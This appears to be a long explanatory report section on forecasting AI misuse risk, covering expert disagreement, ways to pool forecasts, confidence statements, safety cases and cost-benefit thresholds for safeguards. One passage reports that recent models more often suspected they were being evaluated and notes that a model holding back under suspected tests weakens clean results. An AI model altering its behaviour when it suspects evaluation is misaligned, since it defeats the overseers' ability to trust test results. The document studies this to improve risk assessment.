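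Skeptics and concerned participants disagreed most deeply about what counts as evidence. Skeptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species have often died out after humans arrived. Each group also trusted people who thought as it did. Learning that leading alignment researchers had halved their estimates would have been among the most informative news for the concerned group, but it would not have changed the median skeptic's estimate.

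The cruxes may not be reliable. One question was whether AI would kill many people in two separate, worsening incidents by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, concerned participants treated this as one of the worst signs. After about an hour, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if it happened was 17%, lower than before, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%. A facilitator who wants to rank cruxes should give people the full hour.

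Some of the disagreement may not matter for policy. One skeptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity exactly as they would to a 25% chance.

### Whose estimate deserves more weight?

If neither side can persuade the other, an assessor might look at who has been right before. The 2022 tournament offers the best comparison so far, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They argued for four months with incentives to persuade each other, but neither side materially changed the other's views, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. These were the median estimates for engineered pathogens at the end:

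| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 0.8% | 3% | 4 |
| Causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

On extinction, the groups had moved apart. The superforecasters cut their estimate roughly tenfold during the tournament, while the experts' rose slightly.

One reason to be careful with the experts' figures is that only seven of the 14 biorisk experts who started answered the final survey, so each median is a single person's answer. Eight of the original 14 were graduate students. The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median forecast was zero bioweapon attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050, whether by states or by other groups, while the superforecasters expected 0.15 such attacks by states and 0.038 by others. Williams suggests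 that the experts, the superforecasters or both may not have connected their overall estimates with specific routes to disaster, or that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute published the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

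| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result favours the experts by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65 to 1, but multiplying is valid only if the questions were independent. All four depended on how fast AI would improve, and a forecaster who got that wrong would get all of them wrong, so the combined evidence is closer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

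The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect too much progress in the technology they study, and AI happened to progress even faster than its specialists expected. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

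The quarter of participants who were most accurate on these questions were also not consistently more or less worried about the long-term risks than the rest. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen, so a rule that always predicted no change beat most individuals. That rule would keep scoring well every year until the first catastrophe, which it would fail to predict.

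This suggests trusting different people on different parts of a misuse risk model. The experts' better record of forecasting AI progress is a reason to prefer specialists' estimates of when a capability will arrive. That record is little help in deciding whose estimates to trust on how many novices would succeed in a laboratory, where superforecasters came closest, or on how many people want to cause a pandemic.

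Who enters a field also affects its average opinion. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of 10,000 biologists think an engineered pandemic is likely, and that they are 20 times as likely as the others to move into biosecurity. About 69% of the biologists who move will then hold that view, even though only 10% of all biologists do and nobody has learned anything new. To check for this effect, an assessor can ask specialists what they believed before they joined and what changed their minds. The 2022 tournament had a similar selection effect because it recruited some experts for their interest in existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks especially seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

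Incentives can bias people as well. Another reader of the institute's summary argued that AI safety researchers have more at stake than superforecasters. If the danger is real, the researchers' work is among the most important in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. That is a fair point about the study, but people estimating misuse risk can have other incentives. A virologist whose experiments might face new restrictions has a reason to play down the danger, and so does a company that sells the model. Someone's incentives are a reason to check their argument, but they don't show that it is wrong.

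Averaging the estimates of experts who rely on the same sources removes less error than averaging independent estimates. If the errors of *n* experts have an average correlation of *r*, their mean is only as reliable as that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), that is about 1.9 independent experts. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, of which four were 5%. Readers with no firm view may have settled near that figure, in which case their agreement would be little evidence that it is right. Asking each expert to name the two or three sources that influenced them most is a quick way to find shared sources.

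### Three ways to combine three forecasts

Three forecasters might put the yearly risk of some attack at 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%. These figures are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile from Parry and colleagues' panel on outbreaks, treated here as three people's estimates.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the three forecasts divided by three, or 0.44%. The median is the middle forecast, 0.3%. For the geometric mean of odds, each probability *p* first becomes odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The product of the three odds is about 1.52 × 10⁻⁹, and its cube root is 0.00115, which converts back to a probability of 0.11%.

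The highest result is about four times the lowest, and the rules also react differently to an extreme forecaster:

| Rule | Original forecasts | If the lowest were 0.0000001% | If the highest were 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.44% | 0.43% | 3.4% |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.11% | 0.003% | 0.26% |

The 0.0000001% is not far-fetched. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration gave exactly that figure for an AI catastrophe.

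The arithmetic mean is right if one of the three forecasters has the correct model and each is equally likely to be the one. Each forecast then has a one-in-three chance of being the true risk, so the overall risk is their average. The mean is therefore a natural choice for calculating expected harm. Its weakness is that the highest forecast supplies 77% of the total here, so the facilitator should have confirmed that forecast before averaging.

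The median limits the effect of careless answers, whether they are too high or too low. There is also some evidence for using it, because the tournament's median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than its typical participant. However, the medians for separate risks may not add up to the median for the total risk. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack by a state and none of an attack by terrorists, a second thinks the reverse, and a third thinks neither will happen. The median is zero for each kind of attack, although two of the three experts put the total risk at 1%. The biorisk experts' two medians of zero may hide a similar disagreement.

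The geometric mean of odds treats a forecast ten times too high and one ten times too low as equally large errors, which suits people who disagree by factors rather than by percentage points. It also gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling, as long as they agree on how strong the evidence is. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters, but only slightly for rare events. If new evidence multiplied everyone's odds by ten, the arithmetic mean would be 4.0% if they updated first and 4.2% if they pooled first. The main drawback of the geometric mean is that it gives so much influence to anyone who claims near-certainty that a single forecast of zero makes the pooled estimate zero.

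For expected harm, the arithmetic mean is usually the best of the three once someone has checked the high answers, because one very confident person can't pull the combined estimate close to zero when others take the danger seriously. The median is safer for a large survey in which nobody can check each answer. Assessors should choose the method before they see the forecasts, so that they can't pick the one that produces the number they wanted.

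Giving better forecasters more weight helps if they have answered enough similar questions to distinguish skill from luck. The tournament's short-term scores don't justify favouring either experts or superforecasters overall, but they do justify leaving out the comparison group of educated members of the public, who did far worse than both. In the example, doubling one forecaster's weight changes the result less than choosing a different rule for combining the estimates. Doubling the lowest forecaster's weight moves the arithmetic mean from 0.44% to 0.33%, and doubling the highest forecaster's weight moves it to 0.58%.

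Pooling everyone's estimates implicitly weights each group by its size. The tournament's final survey had responses from 73 superforecasters and seven biorisk experts. Even if all seven experts had given higher estimates than every superforecaster, adding them would have moved the median only three or four places up the superforecasters' ranking. It is clearer to report each group's estimates separately before pooling them.

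A pooled number should also be shown with the individual forecasts. Three people who all said 0.44% would have the same arithmetic mean as the three in the example, but readers should treat the two panels very differently. The first panel agrees, perhaps because its members share a source, while somebody on the second is wrong by a large factor, and it would be valuable to find out who.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, illustrates the problem with a die. You know that one side has a star and that three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six. A single probability in that range would hide how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which sides have stars. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly of this kind. For the three forecasters, writing "0.44%, from forecasts of 0.005%,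 0.3% and 1%" takes only a few more words and keeps the information that 0.44% alone would hide.

### What should an outlier do?

The forecaster who said 1% now learns that two equally well-informed colleagues said 0.3% and 0.005%. Philosophers call this peer disagreement, and they have not settled how people should respond to it.

In 2007 papers, David Christensen and Adam Elga argued that equally reliable people who disagree should move their estimates towards each other. Christensen imagines two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, neither has grounds to think that the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident. If the first friend redoes the sum mentally and gets $43 again, that is not an independent reason to discount the other's answer. Elga adds that if you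 could side with yourself whenever you disagreed with a peer, you could conclude after enough disagreements that you were the better judge, without ever checking who was right.

On this view, the outlier should move a long way towards the others. How far depends on the averaging rule, which the argument alone doesn't settle.

Thomas Kelly objects that averaging experts' estimates ignores the reasons behind them. In an invented example, the evidence supports 0.1%, and one expert works that out while another misreads a study and says 10%. If both move to about 5%, the expert who reasoned well has given up a correct answer, and the one who reasoned badly is supposed to be just as reasonable. In a 2010 paper, Kelly argued that people should consider everything they know, including the original evidence and the fact that a peer reads it differently. An expert with an outlying estimate but a strong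 argument may therefore move only a little. An obvious reply is that the expert who misread the study also thinks their own argument is strong. Kelly accepts that when many peers independently reach the same conclusion, their agreement can outweigh one person's reading of the evidence.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises Robert Aumann's theorem that fully rational people who start with the same probabilities, and who all know each other's current ones, can't go on disagreeing. The article also notes doubts about how far the theorem applies in practice, especially because real people don't start with the same probabilities. That doubt applies to the skeptics and the concerned participants, who plainly started with different ones.

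Elga's view allows for such cases. People who disagree about one large question often disagree about many related ones, and then they may have no reason to regard each other as equals on the subject. This describes the adversarial collaboration well, and it may explain how the participants could reasonably change their views so little. But anyone can also excuse themselves from changing their mind by deciding that those who disagree aren't peers, so it is fairer to decide who counts as a peer before seeing their answers.

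The most useful step for the forecaster at 1% is to find out whether the others know the main reason for that high estimate. If the reason is an unpublished laboratory result that they haven't seen, the forecaster should share it when that is safe, and has good grounds to stay near 1% until they respond. If they have seen it and weren't persuaded, Christensen and Elga would recommend a large move toward their estimates, while Kelly would recommend a smaller one whose size depends on how good the argument is. If the forecaster can't name any reason that the others lack, even Kelly's view gives little support for staying at 1%.

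The forecaster should still give the panel the original 1%. If everyone moves to the average before submitting an estimate, the assessor receives three copies of the same number and can't see that anyone disagreed. People can submit their own estimate and use the pooled one for their decisions.

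## How much confidence the evidence allows

Forecasters who agree may all be relying on the same faulty argument, so an estimate needs to come with a judgement about how far to trust it. People often express that judgement in words, and two of the most common phrases, "we cannot rule it out" and "there is no evidence of it", commit the speaker to very little.

### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

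"We cannot rule it out" is true of a danger with a 1% probability and of one with a 90% probability. Anthropic used the phrase in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested. Anthropic had not determined whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use such weapons, and it might remove the safeguards if it concluded that the model could not.

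Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". He was describing a rule for acting under doubt, which was to keep the safeguards until someone showed they were unnecessary. That rule is sensible, but anyone building a risk model would also want to know whether Anthropic thought the chance that the model was risky was 10% or 70%.

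In less than four weeks, OpenAI became more confident that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold, which covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached it (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) of "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, it believed that Astra did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the new evidence, including expert-led tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

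OpenAI's confidence clearly rose, but nobody outside can tell by how much. The three statements fit 10%, 40% and 95% as well as they fit 50%, 60% and 80%. A more useful statement on 7 August would have been: "We think there is a 60% chance that Astra meets the threshold, and expert tests due by 1 September should settle it." (The numbers are invented.)

Even the September finding is only about what Astra can do. OpenAI also stated that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. That separate claim needs its own evidence and level of confidence.

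A judgement that a model is *below* a threshold needs the same care. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for helping people with basic training make known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. "Treated as" again describes a rule for acting, although by then the evidence had become stronger. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, Anthropic had considered CB-1 "likely crossed" by an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

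The CB-2 judgement is harder to interpret. In June Anthropic had put Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 too, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It had also reworded the threshold, which used to refer to help for moderately resourced teams with expert support and now requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model could help a moderately resourced team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. Anyone who quotes "below CB-2" should therefore say which definition applied.

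Anthropic's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no answers and more on the overall level of risk, according to *Section 2* of the same notes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses graded claims such as "very unlikely", "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". These are an improvement, but if the writer means 5% by "unlikely" and the reader takes it to mean 25%, the reader's estimate is five times what the writer intended. A developer can prevent this by printing the intended percentages beside the words. It also helps to state what is uncertain, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 5 after calling the extra help to people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons "limited".

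### How hard did anyone look?

"There is no evidence of it" is true whether a thorough search found nothing or nobody searched. To use invented numbers, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and the model then passes a test that harmless models always pass. The developer could report "no evidence of danger" however good the test was. But the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 2% if the test catches 90% of dangerous models, and only to about 18% if it catches 10% of them.

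Evaluators should report how they searched for a dangerous capability along with what they found, for example: "Three virologists spent 40 hours each trying to get dangerous help from the model and failed. We think they would have succeeded about 70% of the time if the model could provide it." Readers can then see the 70% estimate and dispute it.

That percentage may be falling for the newest models. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If a model holds back when it suspects a test, a clean result is weaker evidence than it would have been a year earlier.

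Warnings can be just as uninformative about probability. In CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic describes the suspicious biology cases of September 2026 as use "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Because of the word "could", this description is compatible with almost any probability that a weapons programme existed.

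### When the argument itself may be wrong

Replacing words with a number doesn't solve the problem if the number is too small to believe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that someone who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has really calculated it on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

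P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument implies that the yearly risk of some attack is 0.01%. We think the argument has a 95% chance of being sound, and that the yearly risk is 1% if it isn't.

- If the argument is sound: 0.01% × 0.95 = 0.0095%
- If it is unsound: 1% × 0.05 = 0.05%
- Total: 0.0595%, or about 0.06%

The total is 0.06%, six times the stated 0.01%, and most of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If more detailed work within the same argument cut the 0.01% to 0.001%, the total would fall only to 0.051%.

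For the same reason, nobody should take some extremely small estimates literally. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster caused by the Large Hadron Collider. A mistake in the physics is far more likely than that, so the figure shows little more than that the disaster is impossible if the theory is right.

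To judge whether an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues divide it into theory, model and calculation, each of which has failed in serious scientific work:

- Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. His theory was incomplete.
- The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction that turned out to matter.
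- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

In a misuse estimate, the theory might be that the need for hands-on skill stops most amateurs, whatever a chatbot tells them. The model is the list of steps, which may omit a route attackers would take. The calculation is often a spreadsheet, and Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use. If the theory has a 98% chance of being adequate, the model a 97% chance given that theory, and the calculation a 99.9% chance, the argument has about a 95% chance of being sound. These inputs are also invented, and 95% is probably too high for a subject as new as AI misuse.

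Long arguments are especially vulnerable to error. A safety analysis for an earlier collider, the RHIC in New York, put the risk of a disaster below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers found a flaw in the analysis. It relied on the Earth's survival so far, but observers can exist only on planets that have survived, however rare those are.

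### Where the 1% comes from

The flaw in the RHIC argument did not mean that the collider was dangerous. Once the researchers had corrected it, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula needs an estimate of the risk in case the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest part to supply. In the invented case it drives the result:

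| Risk if the argument is unsound | Total risk | Compared with the stated 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | the same |
| 0.1% | 0.0145% | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 0.06% | 6 times |
| 10% | 0.51% | 51 times |

The 1% is arguably just another guess. Assessors can make it less arbitrary by asking what they would believe if they had never seen the argument. If experts who hadn't read it put the risk at 0.3%, that is a reasonable fallback, and the total becomes 0.0245%. The fallback has to rest on different evidence, because estimates from experts who relied on the same laboratory trial would share its faults.

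It is better to define "unsound" as containing a mistake that would change the answer by, say, a factor of ten or more. A slip that turns 0.01% into 0.02% is a flaw, but it gives no reason to think the risk is 1%. An assessor who includes every small slip in the 5%, then uses a fallback meant for serious failures, will exaggerate the total.

The same reasoning also pulls high estimates down, but proportionally by much less. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 10%, with the same 95% chance of being sound and the same 1% fallback. The total is 9.55%, so a small chance of error takes less than a twentieth off the high estimate, though it multiplies the low one by six. Getting from 10% down to 2% would require an 89% chance that the argument is unsound. Someone may well believe that about a long, speculative argument, but they then disagree with the argument itself and can't present their figure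 as a small allowance for error.

The effect is symmetrical only at the extremes, where the formula reduces near-certainty that a catastrophe will happen as well as near-certainty that it won't. If an argument gives a 99.9% chance of catastrophe, the same allowance raises the chance of escaping it from 0.1% to about 5%, a fiftyfold increase.

Some readers worry that the reasoning would also count dropping a pencil as a catastrophic risk, because nobody can be completely sure it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel. That answer doesn't settle concerns about AI misuse, because people can describe how the harm would come about. A related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that a large enough imagined harm could justify banning almost anything, however unlikely the harm. *Big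 Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. This is less convincing for a misuse estimate of 0.01%, because most of that estimate comes from the fallback, which could be too high by a large factor.

The chance of error never reaches zero, but a second argument can reduce it. If another team reaches 0.01% by a different method with a 90% chance of being sound, and the two arguments fail independently, there is a 0.5% chance that both fail. The total risk drops from 0.06% to 0.015%. If both teams relied on the same tests of the same model, one flaw could invalidate both arguments, and the second would lower the total much less.

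### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests directly on evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how sure anyone can be of such a claim. This confidence plays the same role as the chance of soundness in Ord and colleagues' formula. If someone is 95% confident that the risk is acceptable, the remaining 5% is the chance that the argument fails to support the claim, not the chance of a catastrophe.

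Barrett and colleagues worked through one small part of a cyber safety case, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. For this claim to hold, monitoring must detect the attack within a day, staff must revise the safety case within five days, and the model must go offline within one more. For illustration, the researchers gave these three conditions confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%. They also assigned confidences to four supporting assumptions, such as that the evidence for a claim is relevant to it.

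Multiplying the seven confidence figures, which assumes that the claims are independent, gave about 20%. Adding up the doubts (100% minus each figure) and subtracting the total from 100% gives a lower limit that holds even if the claims are linked. Here that limit was zero. To reach 95% by either method, all seven figures would have to be about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues think that level would be extremely difficult to reach for any of the claims, and a full safety case has many more than seven. With 50 components at 99.3% each, multiplication gives only 70%.

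These methods can be too pessimistic. A team that spells out its assumptions can get a lower score than a careless team that leaves them unstated. The methods also don't account for links between claims, such as a shared budget or the same staff, and they give no credit when two separate pieces of evidence support one claim. Barrett and colleagues therefore treat the resulting number with caution and put much of their effort into finding "defeaters", specific reasons why part of the argument might fail.

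The people who built the case look for defeaters first, for instance by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Then colleagues who didn't work on it try to break it, and after them outsiders do the same. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where the defence and the prosecution are biased in opposite directions. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Until someone answers a defeater or openly accepts it as a remaining doubt, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, however probable that claim seemed before.

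A simple oversight can undermine a safety argument. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic handled these chats for 11 months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The company then downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. An assessor could have spent weeks studying the filters' accuracy without asking whether they were switched on everywhere.

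Developers can also gain confidence by claiming less. Suppose a developer is 70% confident that its model adds no risk, and 95% confident that it adds less than 0.1% a year. If the added risk is 1% a year whenever the claim fails, the first claim implies an overall risk of 0.3% and the second implies at most 0.145%. (The numbers are again invented, and 1% may be too high for the first claim, which would also fail if the model added only a little risk.) Murray and colleagues make a similar case for claims that include probabilities and ranges. They accept that high confidence is hard to reach, but think it is possible for such claims.

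### One number or a range?

The mean suits calculations of expected harm, but, as with pooled forecasts, it can be far from every value that anyone considers likely. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk of AI systems escaping control, but prefers to show the whole distribution because "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

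It therefore makes sense to add a range whenever plausible inputs would change the answer by more than a factor of two or three, which for catastrophic misuse is nearly always. The range should come with its own probability, such as 80%, and a note on whether it allows for model error, the chance that the argument or calculation is itself wrong. Many ranges don't allow for it. For the invented case above, a simulation that varies only the inputs, with the argument assumed correct, might produce a range of 0.005% to 0.02%. The total of 0.06% would then lie outside that range.

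Sometimes the evidence can't support a figure for a particular purpose. Anterola and colleagues wanted limits that regulators could apply to every company. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to defend any number, so they published a list of what was missing. For cyber, they gave numbers but labelled the success probabilities, attack volumes and several other inputs as their own assumptions. It is reasonable to withhold a number that others would have to obey, but a person who must decide this month whether to release a model still has to act on some estimate, and stating a range as wide as 0.001% to 1% is more honest than stating none.

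### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely at all on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. They don't object to forecasts as research or as a help to companies.

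Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability, and that all three fail for extinction by AI. Insurers count similar past events, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate how often huge asteroids strike by using physical theory and extrapolating from thousands of smaller impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 75th percentile forecast of AI extinction risk among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th percentile forecast among superforecasters.

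Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records don't help much either. Two forecasters could both know the true probability of every event and differ only in that one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every rare danger without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many do, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting it.

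The point about track records is weaker than it looks, because it depends on mixing rare events with common ones. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 500 separate events whose true chance is one in a million, probably none will happen. If the forecasts were right, there would be only a 0.7% chance of seeing none, so a test made up entirely of rare events would quickly show that this forecaster's estimates are too high. But it would not distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, and many disagreements about misuse are on that scale.

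There is also more data on misuse than on extinction. Researchers have measured how many novices complete laboratory tasks and how often AI models break into practice networks, and police have records of some failed plots. Any estimate of how many people would try to kill 100,000 others if AI made it easier is still close to a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism therefore applies fully to some inputs of a misuse risk model and only partly to others, and readers can see which are which if the model is divided into steps.

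A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that the uncertainty applies to both sides. They claim that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk of extinction, which is also an estimate, though without a number. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Another reader raised a problem that supports them. An asteroid forecast can leave out human efforts to deflect the asteroid, but nobody can say what AI development without any safety work would look like, because companies want controllable products anyway. Forecasters can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by stating the safeguards they assume.

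*Big Bang, Low Bar* gives the most practical reply, which is that rough, disputed probabilities are normal in risk management. The engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had no large statistical trials to draw on. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to decide using the evidence they have. A decision-maker who rejects every estimate still acts as if the risk were above or below some level, without stating that level.

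Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure like "0.06%" shouldn't, on its own, persuade anyone to accept a burdensome restriction. They advise forecasters to publish their process and evidence along with the number, and even people who disagree with them about nearly everything else could follow that advice.

### A template

A confidence statement can fit into six lines. The example, in which every entry is invented, answers the question "How much does AI add to the probability that someone deliberately releases a biological agent in 2028 and kills at least 100,000 people, compared with the case where attackers have no general-purpose AI?"

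| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Number | 0.06 percentage points, including model error |
| Range | 0.01 to 0.5 points. We think there is an 80% chance that a better-informed panel would give a figure in this range. |
| Basis | A four-step model with estimates from 12 experts gives 0.01 points. We give it a 95% chance of being sound and use 1 point if it isn't. |
| Weakest assumption | Most novices still fail at hands-on laboratory work, even with the best models available. |
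| What would change it | A new laboratory trial. We would move to 0.3 points if at least a quarter of novices succeed (a 10% chance) and to 0.03 if fewer do. |
| Expiry date | Six months from today, or the release of a clearly more capable model, if that comes first |

The entries should be consistent with each other. Here the weighted average of the two possible trial results is 10% × 0.3 + 90% × 0.03 = 0.057 points, which is close enough to the headline figure.

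## Deciding while experts still disagree

People who disagree about a probability can still agree on what to do, because most decisions depend only on whether the probability is above or below some level. Take the three forecasts pooled earlier, 0.005%, 0.3% and 1% a year, and treat them as the risk of an attack without AI. Suppose that the attack would do $1 trillion of damage, that AI doubles its probability, and that a safeguard would remove half of the increase. (Everything except the three forecasts is invented.) The safeguard is then worth

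*probability added by AI × share removed × harm*

| Baseline risk per year | Added by AI | Removed by the safeguard | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.005 points | 0.0025 points | $25 million |
| 0.3% | 0.3 points | 0.15 points | $1.5 billion |
| 1% | 1 point | 0.5 points | $5 billion |

All three forecasters should want the safeguard if it costs $20 million a year, and none of them should if it costs $10 billion. Their disagreement matters only for prices between $25 million and $5 billion.

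Even in that range, they don't need an exact figure. A $1 billion safeguard breaks even if AI adds 0.2 percentage points, because half of 0.2% of $1 trillion is $1 billion. It is easier to judge whether AI adds more than 0.2 points than to estimate how much it adds, and two of the three forecasters think it does add more. The decision can still depend on how the forecasts are pooled. The safeguard is worth about $2.2 billion using the arithmetic mean of the three forecasts and $1.5 billion using the median, but only $0.6 billion, less than it costs, using the geometric mean of odds.

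Allowing for model error narrows the disputed range by raising its low end. Suppose the forecaster with the lowest estimate, 0.005%, accepts a 5% chance that the colleague who said 1% is right. Her estimate rises to about 0.055%, and the safeguard's value to her rises from $25 million to about $270 million.

### What the sum leaves out

This calculation counts only money. If the attack also killed 100,000 people, and each death counted as $10 million (the rate implied by the outbreak panel's two thresholds), the harm would double to $2 trillion. The $10 billion safeguard would then break even for the forecaster who gave the highest probability. People who agree on the probability may still disagree about how much to count for each death, and no forecast will resolve that disagreement.

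It also treats all mistakes as equally easy to correct. A developer that delays a model unnecessarily can release it later but can't recall published weights, and nobody can undo a pandemic. That is a reason to pay somewhat more than the break-even price for a temporary measure while waiting for better evidence.

The cost of a safeguard also includes the useful work it prevents. A filter that blocks dangerous biology will also block some vaccine researchers. If a $20 million filter costs them $200 million a year in lost work, its total cost is $220 million, and the forecaster with the lowest risk estimate should reject it unless she allows for model error. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out that maritime regulators estimated an industry's benefits from company revenue. They argue that this would work badly for AI because revenue may not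 reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

Finally, the people a safeguard protects are rarely the ones who pay for it. If a developer expects to bear a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, the safeguard is worth only $2.5 million to the developer on the lowest forecast. The developer would then refuse to pay $20 million for it, even though society as a whole would gain.

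### Four rules for deciding

The most direct rule is to set a limit on risk in advance and hold back any model whose estimated risk exceeds it. Koessler and colleagues see several advantages. A company that has already stated its limit can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The same limit can apply to cyber and biological risks, so that money for safety goes where it reduces harm the most. Developers can also choose the cheapest way to get below the limit.

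Nuclear regulators in the UK use two limits. They consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries that set two limits, a company whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

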